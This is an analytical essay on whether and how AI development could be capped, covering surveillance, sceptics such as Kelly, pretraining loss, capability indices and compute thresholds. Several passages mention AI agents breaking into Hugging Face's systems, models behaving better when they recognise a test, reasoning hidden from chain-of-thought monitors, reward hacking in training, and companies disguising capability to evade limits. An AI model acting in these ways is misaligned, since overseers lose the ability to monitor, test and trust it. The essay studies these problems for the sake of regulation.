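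Trump and six technology executives have since signed a one-page White House accord, under which companies promise internal controls, internal checks on those controls, outside auditors and a board committee to read the reports. The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks*. On social media he wrote that the only safeguard the nation needs is a "strong and smart (high IQ) president". People who distrust government have good reason to prefer a statute to this arrangement, since a statute can set criteria and give companies a right of appeal.

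### Watching researchers

A government would have to watch a lot of people to be sure that nobody was secretly building a forbidden system. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* opposes such surveillance even for the most dangerous technologies. It responds to Bostrom's argument that some future invention might be so destructive that only constant worldwide surveillance could prevent disaster. The essay argues that a state with that much power need not use it to protect anyone. Such a state could stay rich and powerful without stopping pandemics, and might even start them. The essay concludes that this surveillance would probably do more harm than good, and certainly would without new ways to restrain the state.

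Carlsmith agrees that the monitoring needed to rule out all secret research on algorithms would be "extremely scary". He is much less worried about monitoring chips. A few companies make the most advanced ones, and developers run them in large data centres that use a lot of electricity, so inspectors can look for the data centres without searching researchers' notebooks. He thinks a large coalition could prevent the most dangerous development this way for at least a few years.

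Enforcing a limit would become more intrusive the longer it lasted. As algorithms improve, a dangerous project needs fewer chips, so inspectors would have to search smaller places and eventually watch people. Someone who opposes mass surveillance could consistently support a two-year limit and reject a twenty-year one.

Carlsmith still wants governments to be able to stop AI development when safety requires it, and he thinks even brief or partial success would be valuable. But he warns that a particular limit could do more harm than good even while the risk from AI remains high. He also thinks it would be a serious mistake to give up technical safety research and campaign only for a ban.

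### Kelly's case that superhuman AI is a myth

Kevin Kelly (2017) does not think there is much to limit. In *The AI Cargo Cult*, an essay for WIRED magazine, he argues that fear of a superhuman AI takeover rests on five assumptions that lack evidence, and he offers five alternatives to them.

| Assumption behind the fear | Kelly's alternative |
|---|---|
| AI is already getting smarter than us at an exponential rate | Intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is meaningless |
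| We will give AI a general-purpose intelligence like our own | People do not have general-purpose minds, and AIs won't either |
| We can make human intelligence in silicon | Cost will constrain the emulation of human thinking in other materials |
| Intelligence can expand without limit | The dimensions of intelligence are finite |
| Superintelligence can solve most of our problems | Intelligence is only one factor in progress |

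Kelly points out that nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin and a gorilla on a single scale of intelligence. A squirrel remembers where it put thousands of acorns, which no human could do. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) raises some of the same doubts, citing a long line of work that disputes what "intelligence" and "generality" mean. These doubts make it hard to draft a law against systems that exceed people. Kelly's point is not much comfort, though, because a system needn't beat people at everything to gain power over them. Skill at hacking, planning and persuasion, unlike memory for acorns, could give a machine a great deal of influence over human affairs.

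The second alternative is an engineering tradeoff. Kelly expects any general-purpose mind to be like a Swiss army knife, which does many things passably and none of them very well. But he also expects people to combine specialised systems into complex "societies of mind". If such a society could run a company better than its managers, they would be no better off than if one general system had replaced them.

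Kelly thinks that a mind made of silicon will think differently from a human one, and he considers this AI's main advantage. MIRI's argument does not require machines to think as people do. MIRI worries about a capable system with goals that nobody chose, and there is little reason to expect a mind very unlike ours to have goals like ours.

Kelly asks why humans might not already be close to the maximum intelligence. The Go program AlphaGo Zero showed that humans were far below the maximum in at least one skill. Kelly's argument about exponential growth is stronger. Ray Kurzweil, who is famous for predicting the singularity, told him that each new level of ability requires an exponential improvement in computing and algorithms, so exponential growth in these inputs produces only steady gains in ability. That is a good reply to Del Monte, who inferred a coming singularity from the growth in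 computing. But if machines can dominate people once they are a few levels above them, steady gains are enough, provided companies keep paying for the inputs.

Kelly's best argument is against what he calls "thinkism", the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. No one can cure ageing just by reading everything written about cells and thinking hard. Someone has to run experiments, and the biological processes in cells take time. Physicists a thousand times cleverer than today's would still need a particle collider. Kelly argues that AI research likewise needs data and trial and error as well as intelligence.

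This does slow some routes to dominance, since it would be hard to take over the world with a technology that takes decades of laboratory work. Other routes depend much less on the physical world. A system can test a hacking method on a computer within seconds, and much of the trial and error in AI research also runs on computers. Del Monte's slow transfer of decisions didn't require any scientific breakthrough either.

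"Thinkism" also weakens the argument from lost benefits. Bostrom's calculation depends on superintelligence greatly extending the lives of people now alive. If new treatments still have to go through years of experiments, more of those people will die before the treatments arrive, whether or not superintelligence is delayed. An opponent of limits can't consistently claim both that superintelligence would quickly cure most diseases and that it could do nothing quickly.

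Kelly admits he could be wrong. He compares superhuman AI to an asteroid strike, which is worth some preparation but should not determine climate policy or city planning. The comparison would be reasonable if the probabilities were similar. Astronomers can track asteroids and calculate that a catastrophic strike is very unlikely in any given year, whereas several leading AI researchers put the danger from AI at 10% or more.

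### Which doubts have survived 2026

Other sceptics have relied on claims about what AI can't do, some of which are now out of date. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* collects several. The writer Cory Doctorow called AI "just a word guessing program", and The Nation held that it could not learn and develop as a human would. Pretraining teaches a model to guess words, but that doesn't mean the model can only repeat what people have written. In 2026, AI systems proved mathematical results that experts had failed to prove for decades. Kelly's claim that a general-purpose system cannot outdo a specialist also looks doubtful, because models that can hold an ordinary conversation now do original mathematics.

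A proof doesn't settle the claim that language models don't *understand* anything, because people disagree about what understanding is. The claim also matters little to the question of dominance, since a program that breaks into a power station does the same damage whether or not it understands what electricity is.

Experimental History's *Infinite midwit* draws a distinction that mathematics can't refute, between objective intelligence, which solves problems with checkable answers, and subjective intelligence, which handles vague problems such as how to live well. The essay argues that AI has only the first, which is why it writes lifeless prose with faultless grammar. The evidence is mostly the author's own judgement of AI's writing. Even if he is right, machines that lack wisdom could still take power, much as unwise people can.

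### Institutions as a brake

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that AI will keep improving quickly and call it transformative, but they expect people and organisations to determine how fast it changes society. They criticise AI executives for assuming that superintelligence would overcome every obstacle. They think some of the industry's strongest critics make the same assumption when they treat slower capability growth as the main protection.

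Kapoor and colleagues give the example of medicine, where AI may find new drugs much faster but clinical trials still take years. They ask how to make testing faster without making it unsafe, a question that defenders of the present system don't take up. To guard against AI's dangers, they want a broad set of defences, of which alignment is only one. They think the most neglected is resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm.

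Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor developed the underlying idea in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They compared AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world without behaving like a separate species. They did not argue that AI would stay weak, so impressive new abilities do not refute their thesis. When disappointment with OpenAI's GPT-5 that summer won some readers over to the thesis, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that these readers might have misunderstood it.

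Kapoor and colleagues make one claim about AI's abilities, that there is a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks whose results are easy to check and on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents conduct open-ended research and write papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the results. AI's progress in mathematics is consistent with this claim, because a computer can check a proof. The test is good evidence that AI cannot yet run a research laboratory alone, but much weaker evidence about the next few years. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat it as models improve.

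Institutions will slow AI only as long as the people in them want to keep their positions. In *The Silent Consensus*, a company gains by removing the managers who slow it down, and its competitors then have to do the same. Hospitals and courts may resist this for a long time because laws require qualified people to make certain decisions. Trading firms and software companies face far fewer such rules. So the ability of institutions to slow AI also depends partly on legal limits, though these restrict what people may delegate to machines, not how capable the machines may be.

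Some dangers can arise before any organisation chooses to adopt AI. OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's systems although no organisation had decided to let them in. Resilience is a sensible answer to such attacks, since better defences would also protect against human hackers. Kapoor and colleagues also grant that slowing change can provide valuable time, so their view leaves room for a temporary limit. They object to relying on a limit alone, because highly capable models will probably become widely available anyway, and the defences will then have to work.

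## Whether machine intelligence can be measured well enough to limit

Any limit on machine intelligence must apply to some quantity. Legislators have chosen training compute. OpenAI suggests pretraining loss, Anthropic wants to add an index of what finished models can do, and several developers' safety policies rely on tests for specific dangerous abilities.

A regulator would ask four things about each measure: whether anyone can know it before training, whether it allows a fair comparison between companies, how easily a company could fake it, and how well it tracks what people fear. Companies normally want their models to look as capable as possible, but under a limit they would gain by making a model look less capable than it is.

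Training compute does best on the first two questions because it can be calculated before a model is finished, and in the same way at every company. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) adds that larger pretraining runs need scarce chips and energy, which regulators can trace, and that the size of a run roughly predicts how capable the model will be. That prediction worked best while companies improved their models mainly by making them bigger. According to an Epoch AI estimate in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, although it was newer and more capable. Anthropic's models below the state thresholds, discussed below, also suggest that compute is becoming a poor guide to capability.

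### Loss and perplexity

For a text of N tokens, where the model gave the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on to the tokens that really came next, the formulas for pretraining loss and perplexity are

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

perplexity = e^loss

Another name for the loss is *cross-entropy loss*. Suppose the next four tokens of a story are "the cat sat down".

| Actual next token | Probability the model gave it | −ln(probability) |
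|---|---|---|
| the | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| cat | 0.25 | 1.386 |
| sat | 0.8 | 0.223 |
| down | 0.4 | 0.916 |

The last column adds up to 3.219, so the loss is 3.219 / 4 = 0.805 and the perplexity is about 2.24. On average, the model's predictions were as uncertain as a choice between 2.24 equally likely tokens. GPT-4 has about 100,000 distinct tokens, according to *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, so a model that guessed evenly among them would have a perplexity of 100,000 and a loss of 11.5.

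The score also depends on how a developer splits text into tokens. Suppose another company's software treats "sat down" as a single token, and its model gives the whole phrase the same overall probability. The total is still 3.219, but dividing it by three tokens gives a loss of 1.07. The two models predict equally well but get different scores. Dividing the total by the length of the text removes the difference. Both models need 4.64 bits for 16 bytes of text, or 0.29 *bits per byte*.

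### Pachocki's proposal

On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 and proposed using loss to set shared limits. Developers would commit not to pass a limit based on loss and other measurements until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, the tools that check the reasoning a model writes out.

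OpenAI measures loss on a fixed snapshot of its own code, which it keeps out of training, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* explains. Its best released model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scores 0.761, and an unreleased model from November scores 0.732. Pachocki expects new transformative abilities to appear between about 0.70 and 0.68, but he does not know which ones, and he thinks OpenAI may not be testing for them. At the pace Cotra and Denain found for most of 2026, OpenAI would get from 0.732 to 0.70 in about two and a half months, so anyone who wants a limit at 0.70 has to decide soon, without knowing which abilities would appear past it.

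Pachocki chose loss mainly because it doesn't go out of date. GPT-4 got nearly full marks on the tests that researchers had used for GPT-2, so those tests could no longer distinguish between better models, though loss still can. A developer can also measure loss when pretraining ends, before reinforcement learning begins, and can forecast it earlier from smaller runs.

Pachocki himself lists four difficulties with using loss as a measure: companies test on different text, loss does not correspond to any task that people care about, it leaves out improvements made after pretraining, and nobody knows how low it can go. Some text is unpredictable, such as the name a programmer gives a variable, so even a perfect model would have some loss. A fall from 0.76 to 0.68 removes half of the avoidable loss if the minimum is 0.6, but only a seventh if it is 0.2. Pachocki warns that near the minimum,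 small reductions in loss will mean large leaps in intelligence. A series of limits set at equal intervals of loss would therefore allow larger and larger leaps.

Companies can solve the first difficulty if they cooperate. In a post reproduced by thezvi, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft reports that the company tested its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's code, with OpenAI's permission. The model scored 0.819, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol, and the comparison is fair because both companies split text into tokens in the same way. For companies that don't, Suleyman suggests using bits per byte. Without such an arrangement, scores from different companies are hard to compare. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 has a loss of 0.237 on Anthropic's own test, but this doesn't show that it predicts text better than Astra.

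Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of measurement. thezvi thinks this is unlikely but possible, since OpenAI concedes that its sample of unseen text is small. OpenAI may also not have corrected for GPT-4 and GPT-4o splitting text into tokens differently.

### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan answered on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's losses as well. He calls loss an excellent research tool, but thinks it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The first is that it misses gains from reinforcement learning, such as those that separate o1 and o3 from GPT-4o. His capability scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of his article, adds GPT-4.5 to the comparison:

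| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

A rule against losses below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o1 and o3, even though o3 scores 12 points higher than GPT-4.5. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all have a loss of 0.279, while their scores rise from 130 to 140.5. thezvi draws a similar conclusion from OpenAI's own curve, where GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little despite being almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came after pretraining.

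Loss matches the index much better for Anthropic's recent models. Kaplan's data include both numbers for seven models from June to November 2026, three of them unreleased. Fable 5 is the weakest, with a loss of 0.250 and an index score of 169.9, and the November internal model is the strongest, at 0.225 and 186.3. Loss puts 20 of the 21 pairs of models in the same order as the index. The exception is the August internal model, which has a slightly lower loss than Opus 5.5 but a slightly lower score.

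Some of that agreement is to be expected, because a company's models tend to improve in every way over time. Still, it suggests that loss is a reasonable guide while a company's methods stay much the same, and that it fails when somebody finds a new way to use reinforcement learning, as OpenAI did with o1. Legislators cannot know when that will happen next. The relationship between loss and capability also seems to change over time. According to 机器之心, OpenAI's loss has fallen much faster since early 2026, but METR found no matching acceleration in the capability index.

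Kaplan also objects that a cap on pretraining alone could make AI more dangerous. Companies would take smaller base models and put them through more intense reinforcement learning. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for this stage, and a mistake in how one of them awards points can teach a model to chase points by any means. As evidence that strong pretraining is safer, he compares four models that went through the same later training. In an automated audit of misbehaviour, where lower is better, the scores improve steadily with the size of the base model:

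- Haiku 5.5: 3.19
- Sonnet 5.5: 3.10
- Opus 5.5: 2.79
- Fable 5.2: 2.67

This evidence is weak, as Kaplan admits. It covers four models from one company, and Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to notice that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better during the audit than it otherwise would.

Stronger pretraining brings its own danger that models will reason without writing it down. This worries Brockman, and Kaplan concedes that models are doing it more. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning had become somewhat harder to read, and Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling what it writes in its reasoning when asked. Kaplan expects monitoring models to improve as well, according to IT之家. Nobody has yet shown which of the two dangers is larger. But Kaplan's objection counts against a limit on loss alone, and Pachocki asked for a limit based on "perplexity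 and other measurements".

### Making a strong model look weak

Kaplan's remaining objection is that loss is easy to manipulate. The AI Futures Project had made the same point two days earlier in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026). Its deliberately silly example is an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model always gives Z a probability of zero, so a single Z in the test makes its loss infinite (−ln 0), and it complies with any limit.

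An auditor would notice that at once, but a company could do it in a way that is harder to detect. Suppose the model is normal except that it gives one token in a thousand a probability e⁵⁰ times too small. This adds 50 / 1,000 = 0.05 to the loss. Astra's 0.761 would become 0.811, worse than any level at which Pachocki reports transformative abilities. An auditor would see the spikes by checking the loss token by token, but not from the average alone.

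Other changes have innocent explanations. Kaplan mentions adjusting the learning rate at the end of pretraining, adding a second training objective, or testing on text in an unfamiliar format. Each can raise the measured loss without weakening the finished product. Larsen and colleagues add that a company might have good reasons to train its model to predict several tokens at once or to fill in gaps, so it would be unclear whether the company was cheating. A company gives up almost nothing by raising its model's loss, because customers don't pay for a low one.

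Larsen and colleagues would have technical auditors read the training code and data, and train the model a little further to bring out any ability the company had hidden. They expect auditors to catch the worst cases and the industry to tighten the standard over time. That is plausible, but the limit would then depend on the auditors' access and skill at least as much as on the formula. Pachocki does not say who would judge compliance.

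Larsen and colleagues also worry that companies under a limit would keep finding better algorithms and hold them in reserve, which they call an *overhang*. Somebody could steal the algorithms, or a company could use them all at once when the limit was lifted and catch up quickly. But Larsen and colleagues argue that nearly every way of slowing AI creates some overhang, and that it does net harm only if the later burst of progress does more harm than the earlier delay did good.

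Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that today's base models are good enough for reinforcement learning alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build smarter systems despite a limit on loss. They still support Pachocki's proposal because they consider it better than no standard, though worse than some other options. They would like it more if it also restricted research on pretraining algorithms.

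### Measuring the finished model

A capability index comes closer to what people care about. Epoch AI, a research organisation, builds its index with item response theory, a method that also lets examiners compare students who sat different papers. Each model gets a capability C and each test a difficulty D, and the expected share of correct answers is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where *a* is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should get half the answers right. A program then finds the values that best fit all the known results. As *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* notes, this works even when no model has taken every test.

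The score is also harder to fake. Kaplan points out that a company can lower its score only by making its product worse, which loses customers, or by lying, which auditors are more likely to catch. Scores can also be compared across companies, provided that one outside body runs the same tests on all of them. According to *Epoch AI*, Anthropic currently extends Epoch's index with hundreds of tests, most of them its own, so its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. In Kaplan's data, Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration but tested OpenAI's in the configuration available to the public.

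An index is not very precise, however. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of about 154, with an uncertainty range from 151.5 to 158.4. On Anthropic's version of the index, o1 and o3 are 6.5 points apart, about the width of that range. Estimates of the rate of progress are even less precise. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has doubled in speed, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times. A company just over a legal limit could easily dispute the measurement in court.

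Tests also become less useful as models approach the highest achievable score. On MMLU, a popular exam in many academic subjects, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. Understanding AI explains that about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that doesn't cheat cannot score much above 93%. Evaluators therefore have to keep writing harder tests, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure.

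Tests for specific dangerous abilities are the most direct measure. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes one for biological weapons. Novices simulate the main steps of an attack, some with access to the model and some without, and examiners measure how much more often those with access succeed. A government can act on the result, but the test concerns what people might do with a model. Examiners would need other tests to learn about machine dominance. Kaplan wants to include one of whether a model can evade the systems that monitor it.

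These tests cover only the dangers that somebody has thought of, and models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models which often reason about what a test is for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, which is surprising because one would expect models to behave better when they recognise a test. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests were useful for ranking models but not for estimating how often they would misbehave.

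| | Training compute | Pretraining loss | Capability index | Tests for dangerous abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone know it before training? | Yes | Only as a forecast | Only as a rough forecast | Hardly |
| Can regulators compare companies? | Yes | With shared text and a correction for tokens | If one body runs the tests | If one body runs the tests |
| Can a company fake it? | With difficulty, if inspectors can see the chips | Cheaply | At some commercial cost | Yes, and the model itself may hold back |
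| Does it track what people fear? | Less and less | Loosely | Fairly well, mixed with harmless skills | Best, for known dangers |

The measures available early predict danger poorly, and better ones can be taken only once the dangerous model exists. This is a reason to combine the two kinds, as Kaplan and Pachocki both propose. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability index, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a record of how much AI is speeding up AI research and how much people still take part in it. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, would give that record, and progress in monitoring, at least as much attention as the usual measures.

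### Applying a legal definition to a present model

The Sanders-Casar bill describes superintelligence as a system that exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. There is no agreed test for this (Infobae column *Otra vez la burra al trigo*, 2026), and GPT-6.2 Astra shows how hard it would be to write one.

Astra's abilities are very uneven. Its loss is about the level at which the mathematical breakthroughs began, yet thezvi judges in *AI #197* that it became both more intelligent and less useful in many ways. Current models also need far more data than people do to learn. According to Dwarkesh in *The sample efficiency black hole*, a person takes in about 200 million tokens' worth of words by adulthood, while leading models train on tens or hundreds of trillions, at least 50,000 times as many.

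In an invented example, a panel compares Astra with people in eight domains. It finds the model better at mathematics, programming, hacking and general knowledge, and worse at learning from few examples, running long projects, practical judgement and original writing. Four out of eight is not "most", so the model is legal. If the panel instead splits programming into web programming, systems programming and data analysis, the model leads in six out of ten domains and its developers face prison. The panel would also have to decide which humans to compare the model with, since a model that is better at chemistry than the average adult may be worse than a chemist.

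Even with an agreed list of domains, counting how many a system leads in could fail to identify a dangerous one. A system ahead only in hacking, planning and persuasion might fall well short of "most domains", but OpenAI has said of human abilities that a dangerous AI "just needs to surpass enough of them". The bill's second definition, which covers systems able to disempower humanity, would in principle cover such a system. But nobody can safely test for that ability directly, so examiners would have to infer it from tests of narrower abilities.

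### Whether intelligence is a quantity

Some critics think the search for a measure is mistaken. Notes from the Circus, a newsletter, argues that nobody has shown that intelligence comes in amounts. It cites the psychologist Joel Michell, who held in 1997 that an attribute is a quantity only if its amounts can be added together, as lengths can. IQ fails this test. It places a person relative to a reference group, and someone with an IQ of 140 does not have twice the intelligence of someone with an IQ of 70. The Mohs scale of hardness similarly ranks minerals by which one scratches which, and places diamond one step above corundum even though diamond is about four times as hard.

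The best-known reply comes from Charles Spearman, who noticed in 1904 that children who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He inferred that a general factor affects performance on all of them. But Han van der Maas and colleagues showed in 2006 that the same pattern can arise without a general factor if separate abilities strengthen one another as they develop.

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter made the most rigorous attempt at a number for machines in 2007. They defined an agent's intelligence as its expected reward V in every computable environment, with simpler environments counting for more:

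intelligence = sum over all environments of 2^(−K) × V

Here K is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment. That length depends on the programming language, or more exactly on the reference computer, and no choice of reference computer is uniquely correct. Hutter and Jan Leike showed in 2015 that this choice can reverse the ranking of agents, so that one that does nothing ranks near the top.

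A limit needs only a measure that ranks systems correctly near the threshold, so Michell's point does little to undermine it. A law against materials harder than quartz, for example, would work with the Mohs scale, which only ranks materials by hardness. Hutter and Leike's result is more troubling because it concerns the ranking itself, and two measures do rank GPT-4.5 and o3 differently. But the result depends on a peculiar reference computer and a sum over every possible environment. A regulator cares about a few environments, such as computer networks, laboratories and financial markets, and can choose tests for those.

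Laws often limit a proxy for what they aim to control. A blood alcohol limit is a proxy for bad driving, though some people can drive competently while over it. The limit works because alcohol usually makes driving worse and drivers can't easily lower the reading except by drinking less. Pretraining loss tracks a model's intelligence to some extent, but developers can usually meet a limit on it easily without making the model less intelligent.

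Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, set similar requirements for a different proxy, the computing power a company uses to make AI more capable. They want restrictions on it to slow progress substantially, even if companies relabel their work to get round the rule, and they want reasonable experts to mostly agree on what counts. They accept that the boundaries are fuzzy and would rather restrict some harmless work than miss work that speeds AI up. This avoids having to define intelligence, but someone still has to decide which research counts as making AI more capable.

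### What would settle the matter

Experiments could help resolve much of this dispute. An outside body could measure the loss of every leading company's base models on the same unseen text, in bits per byte, and give their finished models the same tests. Researchers could then check whether loss and the amount of reinforcement learning together predict the test results of models left out of the original analysis. If they do, a limit based on both could take effect before a model is finished. If a new training method breaks the relationship every year or two, regulators will have to test models after companies have built them.

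A contest would show how easily companies can cheat. One team would try to raise a strong model's loss by 0.05 without making the finished model worse, and auditors with access to the first team's code would try to find out how. Larsen and colleagues expect the auditors to catch crude tricks, but nobody has published evidence on whether they would catch subtle ones.

Researchers could also record now which dangerous abilities they expect at a loss of 0.70, which OpenAI may reach early in 2027. If they are right, governments could set a limit just short of a known danger. If they are as surprised as they were by the mathematical ability at 0.76, a limit on loss could still give people more time, but its level would be a guess.

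## How long a compute cap holds while algorithms improve

Training compute is the easiest of these measures to apply before a model exists, but as algorithms improve, the same amount of compute buys a more capable model every year. If C is the cap and algorithms become g times as efficient each year, the largest legal training run after t years has an effective compute of

E(t) = C × g^t

With g = 6, that is six times the cap after one year and 36 times after two.

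*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers under that cap would match what 10²⁶ FLOP buys on the first day once algorithms had become 100 times as efficient. The number of years this takes is

t = ln 100 / ln g

which comes to about 2.6 years if g is 6 and 4.2 years if g is 3. To hold capability constant, regulators would have to divide the cap by g every year. At g = 6, that means cutting it by about 14% a month.

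| Yearly gain g | Years until 10²⁴ FLOP buys what 10²⁶ bought at the start | Cap that holds capability constant after 1 year | The same after 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.2 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 3.7 × 10²² |
| 6 | 2.6 | 1.7 × 10²³ | 4.6 × 10²¹ |
| 9 | 2.1 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 1.4 × 10²¹ |
| 20 | 1.5 | 5.0 × 10²² | 1.3 × 10²⁰ |

### How fast algorithms improve

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year. They first put 179 models on a single capability scale, using results from 38 benchmarks. GPT-4 scores 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 scores 2.65. They then separated the effect of algorithms from the effect of compute:

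1. They compared models that Meta had trained with the same data and algorithms but different amounts of compute. On average, multiplying compute by *e* (about 2.7) raised the score by 0.168.
2. For models at the frontier, they subtracted the part of the score that compute explains. The remainder rose by 0.297 a year.
3. They worked out how much extra compute would have produced the same rise. The answer is e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

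By the same arithmetic, a hundredfold gain in effective compute raises the score by about 0.77 points, nearly three quarters of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Ho and colleagues also found that frontier scores rose by 0.55 points a year in total. If algorithms alone would add 0.3 points a year, freezing compute would roughly halve the rate of progress, as long as algorithms kept improving as fast as before.

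The estimate is shaky because its first step uses only twelve models from three families. The LLaMA 2 family alone would give a g of 4, and LLaMA 3.1 alone would give 20. The full range runs from 1, meaning no progress, to 50, at which the proposed cap would lose its hundredfold margin in 14 months.

Earlier studies found slower progress. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that effective compute doubled every 8.4 months, which makes g about 2.7. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) found a doubling time of about nine months for programs that recognise images. The 2024 estimate covers only pretraining, whereas Ho and colleagues scored finished models, so their estimate also includes gains from later training. Their broader estimate is more relevant for judging a cap.

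All of this evidence predates 2026. That year, METR found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That finding covers progress from every source, including extra chips. But if algorithmic progress alone doubled in speed, two years of gains would arrive in one, and g would rise from 6 to 36. The 10²⁴ cap would then last about 15 months by the measure used here.

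### The Claude models below 10²⁶ FLOP

On 4 December 2026, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Many took far fewer. These counts include reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. Another commenter there guesses that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, exceeded 10²⁶.

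According to 机器之心, Kaplan also thinks a developer that put no limit on the speed of its own research might stay at the frontier without ever running a training job above 10²⁶ FLOP. If he is right, a cap at that level would do little to slow such a developer, and some of the most capable models would still fall below the California and New York thresholds.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the rules had already failed to cover the Hugging Face break-in because they relied on the compute threshold alone, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for large developers. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because he believes it trains its models more efficiently.

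David Sacks objects that a 10²⁵-FLOP threshold would burden smaller developers and help rich laboratories. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he put the threshold at about a hundredth of the compute leading models use. Four days after he spoke, Anthropic's disclosure showed a much smaller gap for many of its models. Applying a law only to large developers also addresses most of his objection. A cap can't exempt small developers as easily, because a dangerous model is just as dangerous when a small company makes it.

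Lowering the threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ offsets about 15 months of algorithmic progress if g is 6, or 25 months if g is 3. Legislators who write a number into a statute would therefore have to amend it every year or two. The Sanders-Casar bill avoids this by having the head of the new department adjust the number annually.

### Capability that a training cap doesn't count

Reinforcement learning made o1 and o3 much more capable than GPT-4o at almost the same pretraining loss. A cap on all training compute includes reinforcement learning, but a developer can still choose how to divide its allowance. If extra compute improves a model more in reinforcement learning than in pretraining, the developer will shift compute there, and the cap will allow a more capable model than legislators expected.

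A cap on training compute does not limit the compute a model uses to reason at run time. A reasoning model writes out many intermediate steps before it answers, and each token takes roughly two FLOP per parameter. Suppose a developer uses its full allowance of 10²⁴ FLOP to train a model with 50 billion parameters. A 500-token answer then takes 5 × 10¹³ FLOP. If the model first writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning, the answer takes about 100 times as much. The developer could produce 200 million such answers before it had used as much compute to run the model as to train it.

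Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. The timing alone doesn't prove that this shift caused the speedup, but every model that raised the frontier in Ho and colleagues' data after October 2024 was a reasoning model.

Developers could also use an older, larger model to teach a new one, which is called distillation. The new model then gets some benefit from compute that isn't counted in its own total. The leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, but IFP, an American think tank that ChinaTalk cites, thinks distillation lets the Chinese laboratories close half of the lead this should give the Americans. A cap could include the compute of any teacher model, but inspectors would then need to know where the training data came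 from.

### Whether a cap would slow the algorithms too

The formula treats g as fixed, but researchers need compute to find better algorithms. They try an idea on small models, and then on larger ones to see whether it still works. Kaplan himself calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. ChinaTalk argues that a shortage of chips gives Chinese laboratories a reason to economise but also limits how many experiments they can run. It concludes that American laboratories still produce far more of the important innovations.

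Some algorithms also help mainly large models. Tom Davidson illustrates this with invented figures in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026). Mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the model works on each token, might make training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ FLOP and four times as efficient at 10²⁵. A developer restricted to smaller runs would gain less from such a design and might not notice its value.

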